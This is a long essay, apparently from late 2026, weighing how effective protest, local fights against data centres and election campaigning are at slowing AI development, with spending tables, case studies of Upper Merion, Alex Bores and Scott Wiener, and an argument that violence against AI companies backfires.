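Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, which set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, among other offences, and said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named people who ran AI companies.

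PauseAI condemned the attack. It confirmed that the suspect had joined its public chat server but said he had no role in the organisation. Altman asked for calmer language about AI, while accepting that people had good reason to be anxious about it.

The attack had no obvious effect on policy, and no poll seems to have separated its effect on public opinion from that of the year's other events. Hundreds of people still marched peacefully on OpenAI three months later, but nobody knows how many stayed away because they didn't want to be associated with violence.

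MIRI argues that violence would poison public debate and make international agreement, the only thing it thinks can work, harder to reach. It makes this case in *Are you saying we should panic?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in reply to sceptics who argue that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would already be attacking researchers. The Unabomber killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 but did not reverse industrialisation. MIRI adds that societies did not survive the Second World War or the Cold War by panicking.

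Most of the evidence supports MIRI's view, although MIRI has an obvious interest in distancing itself from attackers. Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that peaceful ones moved nearby voters towards the Democrats, who were more favourable to civil rights. He used rainfall, as the Tea Party study did, to estimate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968. He estimated that they moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's presidential election. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups and found that they had achieved only 7% of their policy aims.

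Riots and terrorist organisations differ from one man with a petrol bomb. Intimidation also sometimes hurts its target. In the early 2000s British animal-rights activists threatened people connected with Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals, until banks and insurers refused to deal with it. The government then provided those services itself, and Huntingdon went on testing. Parliament created new offences to protect such companies, and courts sent the campaign's leaders to prison.

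An attack on an AI company would have even less chance of stopping the work, because several other companies are building the same thing. It could also silence the current and former AI company employees who have done most to alarm the public. Their warnings brought PauseAI tens of thousands of supporters in September, but they may be less willing to side with a movement that they think might firebomb their homes.

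## Local votes and petitions against data centres

Residents who object to a new data centre often succeed, while protesters outside AI companies' offices have yet to stop anything those companies wanted to do. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers. AI companies need enormous ones to train their models and run them for customers, and the largest now proposed would each use as much electricity as a city.

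### How much opponents have stopped

Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reported that 833 groups in 49 US states were opposing data centres by the end of March 2026, about twice as many as three months earlier. Two organisations track what such groups achieve. Data Center Watch counts projects that local opponents blocked or delayed (*Q1 2026*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its totals for other periods. Heatmap News counts only cancelled projects (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Its earlier figures appear in its *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) and in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

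| Period | Blocked or delayed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | 20 projects, $42 billion, 3.5 GW |
| April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | no separate figure |
| July to September 2026 | no figure | about $130 billion |

These sums are rough because only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost. A third tracker, Relae, puts cancellations from July to September at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. It found 16 cancelled projects (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

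On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts and five that banned them outright. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory, and a ban has no effect in a town where nobody planned to build. But the results fit the polls. In October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

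### From petition to lawsuit in Upper Merion

In 2026 the developer Brian O'Neill wanted to build a 4.6-million-square-foot data centre campus in Upper Merion, a township outside Philadelphia. Patti Erickson, who lives near the site, spent the spring and summer rallying her neighbours against it. *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (DuChene, 2026) reports that she told township meetings the machines would whine constantly and the generators would pour out smoke. More than 17,000 people signed a petition. That is about half the township's population, so many signers probably lived elsewhere.

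O'Neill estimated that the campus would bring in $55.4 million a year in local taxes, most of it for schools, but in August the township's elected board of supervisors unanimously refused permission. WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* reports that the chair, Tina Garzillo, called the plan "speculative and conceptual" because O'Neill had supplied no traffic, sewer or emergency plans. Residents had talked mostly about noise, pollution and water, but a refusal based on missing documents is easier to defend in court.

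O'Neill sued the township in September to force it to approve the plan. On 19 October he withdrew a separate zoning appeal. Erickson and her neighbours celebrated, but his lawyer said he was only changing tactics. After about half a year of campaigning, the residents had stopped the project for the time being.

O'Neill had also withdrawn an earlier application, for a data centre in nearby Plymouth Township, during a packed hearing in November 2025. Montco.Today's *Organizers Celebrate Small Win in Fight Against Conshohocken Data Center* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to a dispute over whether he had the legal right to apply. A year later he had a proposal pending for the same site.

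Other fights in Pennsylvania were shorter, and their length depended partly on the kind of approval the developer needed. In South Annville, a developer asked the township to rezone 58 acres for a $1.7 billion project, then withdrew a week after the planning commission voted against the request. By then, opponents had gathered just over 500 signatures, according to Baxtel's *$1.7bn Lebanon County Data Center Plan Withdrawn by Developer*. A township has wide freedom to refuse rezoning, but much less when its rules already allow a use on certain conditions, because the board then has to judge whether the applicant meets them. East Vincent's fight over an application of that second kind lasted about five months, from December 2025 to May 2026. The township rejected the plan after two advisory commissions recommended rejection, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

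Some victories achieve little. In East Whiteland, after months of protest, the developers dropped a plan for a 1.7-million-square-foot data centre and went back to one that was 12% smaller, at 1.5 million square feet, which the township had approved in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Developers revert to 1.5M-square-foot data center proposal in Chesco*, 2026). In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began a few weeks later.

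### Why a few hundred people count for so much

An MP has tens of thousands of voters and seldom decides anything alone, whereas a single local official can decide a vote on a data centre. In North Coventry, a Pennsylvania township of about 8,000 people, supervisors voted 3–2 in February 2026 to oppose a data centre, in front of roughly 100 residents. The developer, which had not yet applied, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it gave up because of "this much public pushback". In October, seven councillors in Archbald, another small Pennsylvania town, rejected a campus that would have used 1.6 GW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NEPA Town Kills 1.6 GW Wildcat Ridge Data Center Campus, 7-0 Vote* (2026).

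A developer may also need several approvals, and opponents can stop the project by blocking any one of them. For example, if a project needs four approvals and has an 85% chance of getting each, it has a 52% chance of getting them all. If residents lower each chance to 70%, the overall chance falls to 24%.

Ballot measures can be just as small. In many Ohio towns, residents can put an ordinance to a vote by collecting signatures equal to 10% of the town's votes in the last election for governor, so 200 signatures are enough if 2,000 people voted.

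As with marches, adding one more name to a petition of 17,000 does almost nothing, but starting a group where none exists can add much more. Karen Feridun, an environmental activist, created a Facebook group about Pennsylvania's data centres in January 2026, and it had more than 500 members two months later, according to The Express' *More data center proposals keep coming to PA* (2026). Reading a draft ordinance may also be worth an evening. Pennsylvania officials argue that they must allow for every type of development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so several townships are writing rules for data centres instead of banning them. If a resident finds a gap in those rules, the neighbours may avoid a much longer fight.

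Small groups also win because some developers are ready to leave. These wins do less to reduce AI risk, because the developers who give up most easily often have another site to go to.

### How much computing capacity is lost

S&P Global expects US data centres to need 82.3 GW in 2026, about 18 GW (28%) more than in 2025.

The projects cancelled from January to March would have cost about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $260 billion in cancellations up to the end of September comes to about 22 GW, more than the country adds in a year. This is a crude estimate, and the true capacity could be several times smaller if the later figures include the computers, which cost more than the buildings. It could also be larger, because Heatmap's total excludes projects that never disclosed a cost.

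Most of that capacity would not have been a net addition, however. The loss is

capacity lost = B × r × (1 − m)

B is the cancelled capacity, r is the fraction of B that developers would otherwise have built, and m is the fraction of that capacity they build elsewhere. Many proposals fail even without opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and electrical equipment. Up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction. Nobody seems to have tracked where cancelled projects move, so the values of r and m below are guesses.

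| Would otherwise have been built | Of that, built elsewhere | Capacity lost | Time the US takes to add as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 22 GW | over 14 months |
| half | half | 5.5 GW | nearly 4 months |
| a third | three-quarters | 1.8 GW | about 5 weeks |
| a third | all | none | none |

The third row seems the most realistic for a period in which most refusals were local. In that row, the country permanently loses 1.8 GW and developers move another 5.5 GW to new sites. The table doesn't include the time it takes to move. If each move delays capacity by a year, the country is also short of that 5.5 GW for a year.

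Opponents could soon stop many more projects. About $1 trillion of investment now faces local opposition, and roughly half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled. If half of that $1 trillion is cancelled too, that would be a sixth of the $3 trillion that Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts in US projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030.

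Moving a project also gets harder as more places refuse. In July New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Its pause covers those using more than 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year. Texas, an obvious place for displaced projects to go, paused new approvals in August. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that this could delay about 300 large projects but didn't cover many others. In September the governor extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). Some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives now want a national moratorium.

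A national moratorium would stop developers from moving elsewhere in the country, but they could still build abroad. The US government would have less power to inspect or shut down data centres there, though it could refuse to license the export of advanced chips to them. The moratorium would be counterproductive if the most capable AI ended up under a government that cared less about safety. In 2001, Yudkowsky similarly feared that an attempted ban would be counterproductive. A local refusal carries little of this risk, because a developer who loses in one township will usually try another before going abroad.

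### Whether it slows the most advanced AI

A company short of computers can raise prices or limit free users before it delays training its next model. Data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites, and those uses may be cut back first. So if the country has 10% less new capacity, development of the most advanced AI probably slows by less than 10%. But AI agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, and they need a lot of computing power. A general shortage would make it more expensive to use AI to speed up AI development, which is one of the likelier ways for people to lose control of AI.

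An organiser might spend 300 hours on a campaign and raise the chance of stopping a 500-megawatt project by ten percentage points, which would stop 50 megawatts on average. Under the third row's assumptions, only a twelfth of that is really lost, or about 4 megawatts, as much as the country adds in two hours.

A two-hour delay gives everyone working on safety two more hours before a given advance in AI arrives. If there are 2,000 safety researchers and they work a quarter of the hours in a week, they gain about 1,000 hours of work in total, well above the 300 hours she spent. If the companies protect their most advanced research so well that it slows only a tenth as much, the gain is 100 hours, and she would have done more by working with the researchers, provided that she was as good at it as they are. All of these inputs are invented, and how far the companies can protect that research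 is probably the hardest to estimate.

### Power bills and political power

Few people seem to oppose data centres because they fear losing control of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports worries about pollution, and credits Black environmental organisers who had fought pollution for years. Zoning law also discourages arguments that aren't about land use, because that is what a township board is supposed to decide on. A resident who talks about extinction gives the board nothing it can act on and may help the developer's appeal.

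These motives still gave opponents of data centres political power that campaigners against superintelligence lack. State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and both parties proposed statewide pauses. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that after New York acted under its Democratic governor, AI advocates feared that other Democrats would copy it. After the November votes, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas could force companies to hand over documents about model safety as well as water use. Politicians who have defied the industry and won may also be more willing to do so again.

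Companies can satisfy most local complaints about data centres without making AI any safer. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) explains that New York will use its pause to study the effects on the electricity grid, water, air and climate, and that it wants developers to help pay for the grid. A company that builds its own clean power plant and recycles its water could meet all of these demands and still train any model it liked. The developers of Project Jarvis, a 1 GW data centre in Florida, had already offered to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road. Neighbours still objected, but people elsewhere may accept such an offer. Legislators may then treat a law on power bills as enough, which is a risk with any modest law.

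So far, there is more evidence that opponents of data centres have power than that anyone has used it to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Project Jarvis comes closest to an exception. Its developers withdrew after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI, but they had lost a key planning vote four months earlier. A better test would compare how legislators from districts with and without data centre fights vote on AI safety bills.

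For someone whose main fear is loss of control, opposing a local data centre would therefore slow AI development only modestly, and the political benefit is uncertain. It makes most sense for a person who also minds the noise or the bills, since they can argue honestly on grounds the board may consider. They could do more about AI risk by lobbying the state, which can regulate much more than land use. While New York decides on its conditions for large data centres, a resident could ask their state legislator to let inspectors find out which models a company trains there and to require the operator to prove it can shut the computers down quickly. The British amendment that ControlAI helped to draft would similarly have let a minister order a shutdown. A legislator who already knows the resident from a campaign about power bills has a reason to listen.

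## Votes, campaign work and small donations in the 2026 US elections

A resident whose legislator won't listen can help elect a different one. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Two House candidates had written some of the country's best-known AI safety bills. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, lost his primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in San Francisco.

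### Alex Bores in New York

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. The act requires developers of frontier models to publish detailed assessments of catastrophic risks and plan how to reduce them, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. He ran in Manhattan's 12th congressional district (NY-12), where the winner of the Democratic primary could expect to win the seat. The retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, had endorsed another candidate, Micah Lasher (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*, 2026).

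Bores was the main target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The network's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. In a report carried by Newsday, it said it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead, and it accused Bores of being Anthropic's candidate. Public First, a rival network with large donations from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

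*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts spending for him at $19 million because it includes other groups that favour AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two networks and gives a combined total of $21.3 million for and against him. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave another $10 million to help Lasher.

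Bores (2026) argued in The Nation that the only answer to organised money is organised people. His supporters messaged everyone they knew in the district, held parties where they did this together, gave money and stood on street corners in temperatures above 90°F. One of them, Tom Smith, wrote in a forum post shortly before the vote that many of the people he met knew only a sentence or two about any candidate, often from an attack ad about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir. Several seemed to decide for Bores within half a minute of hearing that a big Trump donor was paying for the ads.

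Smith guessed that a good canvasser won a third of a vote per hour and a poor one a tenth. He also thought 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. On those figures, 30 hours of good canvassing would win ten votes and raise Bores's chance by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. These are a committed volunteer's estimates, although he had already set his votes-per-hour figures well below the roughly one vote an hour that canvassers reported to him.

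Lasher won with 39% to Bores's 35%, according to the unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). The gap was a few thousand votes. If it was 3,000, volunteers would have needed about 9,000 more hours of good canvassing to close it. Nobody knew the margin beforehand, so this doesn't show that the canvassers were wrong to try.

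A more serious doubt is whether a Bores victory would have changed much. The two networks and their allies had spent $27 million on the race, but Bores and Lasher both supported the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored it, supported a moratorium on data centres, and promised after winning to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

Eric Neyman, who had urged people worried about AI to give to Bores, expected two further benefits from a Bores victory. He thought other House Democrats would treat Bores as their expert on AI. He also wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid AI safety positions for fear of Leading the Future, and that a victory would reduce that fear.

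Bores's defeat should have increased it, but politicians could read the result either way. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits until the attacks made him well known (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin supported Bores, and his account leaves out the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf, which must also have helped.

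### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener began in a much stronger position. He had represented San Francisco in the state senate for nearly a decade and had sat on the city's board of supervisors before that. In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance to the November election regardless of party. In June, Wiener took 41%, Connie Chan, a city supervisor, about 29%, and Saikat Chakrabarti nearly 15%, according to Rodríguez's *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (2026). 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026) reported that Chakrabarti had spent more than $8 million.

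Gila (2026), a local writer, saw Wiener's supporters along Market Street throughout the morning of the primary and several of Chan's in a park the day before. Chakrabarti boasted that 500 volunteers had left leaflets at 20,000 doors, but Gila thought he had mostly reached voters through Instagram, text messages and post. Chan told KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026) that she had mobilised hundreds of volunteers. Wiener and Chan, who advanced, had the more visible volunteers, but they were also the two who already held office in the city, so we can't tell from one writer's observations how much the volunteers helped.

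Wiener also got attention from donors worried about AI. The forum post *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* asked readers to contribute, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm supported him. But 48 Hills, which preferred Chan, described him as the candidate of the technology and property industries, so his victory over her in November was not simply a defeat for the industry he had tried to regulate.

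An extra volunteer probably did less for Wiener's chances than for Bores's, because Wiener had a 12-point lead after the primary. But the outcome of Wiener's race may have mattered more, because Bores's rival Lasher had backed the same AI bill as Bores, while Wiener's rival Chan had no comparable record of AI legislation.

### What a vote or a gift is worth

Smith reports that about 2% of open-seat primaries (those in which the current member isn't running) are decided by 100 votes or fewer. If each of those margins is about equally likely, one extra vote has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the winner. Parfit's figure for a presidential election was 1 in 100 million. A member of the House can do far less than a president. But most districts are safe for one party, so a person who votes only in November misses the primary, where their vote is most likely to affect who wins.

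The law caps donations to candidates but not to charities. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give. If a good charity is short of $350,000, one large funder can cover it all, leaving small donors with nothing to add. A campaign needs at least 100 donors to raise that much for a primary, and donors who give the maximum are hard to find. Smith calculates that even among open-seat House candidates who raised substantial money, the median had only 28 of them.

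A rich supporter can give any amount to a super PAC instead, but each dollar buys less. Television stations must charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but don't have to offer those rates to super PACs. A super PAC also can't pay the campaign's own bills. Smith says Bores's best volunteer lost an hour and a half a day because the campaign hadn't paid for a parking space near his home.

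Still, super PAC advertising replaces some of what small gifts would have bought. Smith thought that $3,500 won Bores about 25 votes ($140 each) on the day he launched his campaign, but only about four ($875 each) near the end, when the race had much more money in it.

Neyman's estimate for the launch was less optimistic. A reader's comment on *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* quotes his guess that $85,000 given on 20 October 2025 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, a gift of $3,500 would add 0.04 points, the same as 30 hours of good canvassing by Smith's figures, and a gift of $50 would match about 26 minutes. On these estimates, a good canvasser who took home less than about $117 an hour would have done more by canvassing for an hour than by donating an hour's pay.

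The cap on donations to a candidate prevents a billionaire from making small gifts unnecessary, but a small gift still adds little. Someone who can afford only $50 may do better to persuade a richer friend to give, because most candidates still have many potential donors who could give the maximum and haven't.

### Experiments on canvassing and advertising

Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) ran the best-known experiment on canvassing with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. They randomly chose which households would receive a nonpartisan visit, telephone call or letter urging them to vote. Visits raised turnout by eight or nine percentage points among the people canvassers spoke to. Letters raised turnout slightly, and calls had no effect. Most later experiments have found smaller effects from canvassing.

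That makes Smith's guess plausible. If a canvasser talks to six supporters an hour and makes each of them four percentage points more likely to vote, the canvasser adds about a quarter of a vote per hour. But the New Haven canvassers had addresses, while Bores's volunteers had to stop strangers on the pavement, many of whom lived outside the district or weren't registered as Democrats.

Changing someone's mind is harder than getting a supporter to vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that canvassing, calls and advertising have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. The experiments did show effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Volunteers who want to persuade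 people can therefore do more in a primary, while those who help in November can do more by getting supporters to the polls.

Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tested advertising in Texas, where the governor's re-election campaign let them randomise when and how heavily about $2 million of advertisements ran in different areas. The television advertisements raised his support strongly, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) compared repeated elections between the same two candidates and found that spending made very little difference to the result.

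Single races can point either way on whether money matters, and they don't show what would have happened without it. In Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, Smith notes, Zach Wahls led by about 15 points until a super PAC spent roughly $10 million backing his opponent, who won by about 25. In a 2022 House primary in Oregon, Carrick Flynn, whom many effective altruists supported, lost by 38% to 19% despite some $13 million spent on his behalf, by one count in the forum discussion *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn*. The Texas experiment does suggest that spending a large sum in the last days of a primary can matter, and that an early advertisement is mostly wasted unless it brings in other donors.

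### How much AI groups spent

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from $50 million to $250 million. The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs as well as the AI groups.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| over $50 million | All AI-related super PACs up to late June (Rogelberg) |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, in primaries only (Sledge) |
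| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' reported spending for or against candidates, up to 6 November (Gage) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, from White's tracker (Stan) |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together (White) |

White puts the cryptocurrency groups' share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with the figure from her tracker. The gap between $72.3 million and $79 million probably comes from late reports and different decisions about which groups to include. For one Senate candidate, official filings on 6 November showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, when the press was already reporting $4.8 million.

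Of Gage's total, $44.4 million came from groups that favour AI safety and want stricter rules, compared with $27.9 million from groups that want lighter ones.

### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that they also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who took a hard line on data centres.

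Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network also lost the other two races that Gage counts as competitive, in Montana and North Carolina.

All four Democrats Gage lists as backed by Public First, including Wiener, won. Of its five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In one Florida district, Public First backed the losing Republican while Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz.

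Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they associated with the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Gage credits the groups with 11 wins out of 11, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat from Los Angeles, so the national swing can't explain his defeat.

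### Whether AI decided the results

Gage names 12 November races in which one or both of the large networks took part. Guessing that the Republican would lose would have been right in ten of 11 races, excluding San Francisco, where both candidates were Democrats. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right in only seven. These are only a few races, and the networks chose them, but a candidate's party clearly predicted the result better than who paid for the advertisements.

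AI isn't needed to explain the size of the swing either. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm election. Republicans lost about 40 in 2018, in Trump's first term, when hardly anyone was campaigning about AI.

The strongest evidence on the other side is NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Yet in October only 3% of respondents told NBC that data centres were the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found after the election that AI was the main reason for just 1%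 of votes. In June, Rogelberg had cited research that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues.

Pollsters asked different questions. A voter who calls prices, health care, immigration and data centres all major factors counts towards the 56%, but can name only one issue as the most important. An issue can also be a major factor without changing someone's vote. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

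Even a few voters can decide a close race. Suppose half of NBC's 3% switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centres. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would move by three points. That would be enough to turn a two-point Republican win into a one-point Democratic win.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records in favour of speeding up AI. This alone doesn't establish that those records hurt them, because a large share of the Republicans who survived may have had similar ones. Newsweek scores congressional Republicans as leaning towards data centres on average. A more useful comparison would be whether sceptics lost less often than other Republicans in equally close districts.

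The evidence on whether advertising against data centres wins votes is mixed. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that Sherrod Brown spent millions over the summer calling Husted "the face of data centers" in Ohio. Brown won, although cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop him. But Reason noted that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to attack. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to raise the subject.

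As an issue, AI therefore probably decided a few close contests and helped Democrats a little in many others. As with the local votes on data centres, little of that help seems to have come from fear of losing control of AI. Buchanan's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, but they grouped those companies with health insurers and drug companies.

The results may have influenced politicians more than voters. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that made legislators afraid to oppose the industry. White explains that Fairshake kept its reputation partly by spending small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway. This year it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. A legislator who saw Leading the Future lose its three competitive races has less reason to fear it than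 Neyman's contacts had in the spring. The network still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

### The risk of becoming one party's cause

Voters have not yet divided by party over AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a Newsweek webinar that there was little difference between the parties in places that voted to restrict data centres. Newsweek gives the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress similar scores on AI safety, but very different scores on data centres.

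The election could change this. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to keep using the issue, so it had reason to publish a favourable result. But party strategists will have noticed the result. Gage writes that the groups behind the 11 successful attacks want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, so they won't be in Congress to argue for safeguards.

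A party that adopts a cause has a reason to act on it once in power, and groups that try to please both parties may get little from either. But a policy that only one party supports may be repealed when the other takes power, as happened with climate policy. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported a limit on carbon emissions. By 2022 the parties had moved so far apart that Congress passed its largest climate law without any Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. Safeguards against losing control of AI would have to last through many changes of government. Until January 2029, any federal law also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats can't pass one alone.

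Republicans who support AI safety are especially valuable to the cause, and they can win elections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. A conservative who volunteers for a candidate like Fiefia, or asks about AI at a Republican primary meeting, probably helps more than another volunteer for a Democrat in Manhattan would.

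Political donations are also public. One commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* reported hearing from government employees that the Trump administration was illegally checking people's records for support of Democrats. Another thought that such fears were exaggerated and that few of the people who held back from donating would ever work in government. Canvassing leaves no entry in a public database, which is an advantage for someone who hopes to work on AI policy under a Republican president.

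## What followed when most Americans came to fear AI

By November 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but few chose a candidate because of it in that month's elections. People who work on AI risk had disagreed for years about what would happen once the public shared their fear.

### What people had predicted

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought panic was the most likely thing to turn the public against AI, and that it would help unworkable policies pass. His 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gave a different reason for pessimism. He argued that a fire alarm mainly lets people know they can leave the building without looking foolish, and predicted that no event would ever give people the same assurance about reacting to AI.

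He cited an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Three-quarters of the people waiting alone reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one person in ten did.

A writer in the effective altruism movement made a much more hopeful forecast in late 2023. The writer argued that AI would improve visibly over several years, giving people time to notice the danger, and that people naturally care about not letting AI kill everyone. Governments would therefore regulate AI strictly without further pressure from people worried about extinction. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain had held the first international summit on the subject. The writer gave a 60% to 90% chance that by 2035 the United States would have sensible rules for uncovering deception in the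 most powerful models, for example by testing them in simulations.

If that is right, one more person campaigning for regulation adds little, and effort should go into making the regulation good. The writer cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as a warning. It passed with strong support from both parties, but it made breaking a digital lock illegal even where the copying itself was legal, and some critics say it discouraged research on computer security.

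Others expected the public to ignore AI risk. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that a single vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study policy and lose nothing by believing whatever feels best. The same reasoning applies to AI risk, since hardly anyone can change the outcome alone. On this view, what people believe about AI depends on whether the belief makes them seem clever or unhinged to their friends, and ignoring the subject is easiest.

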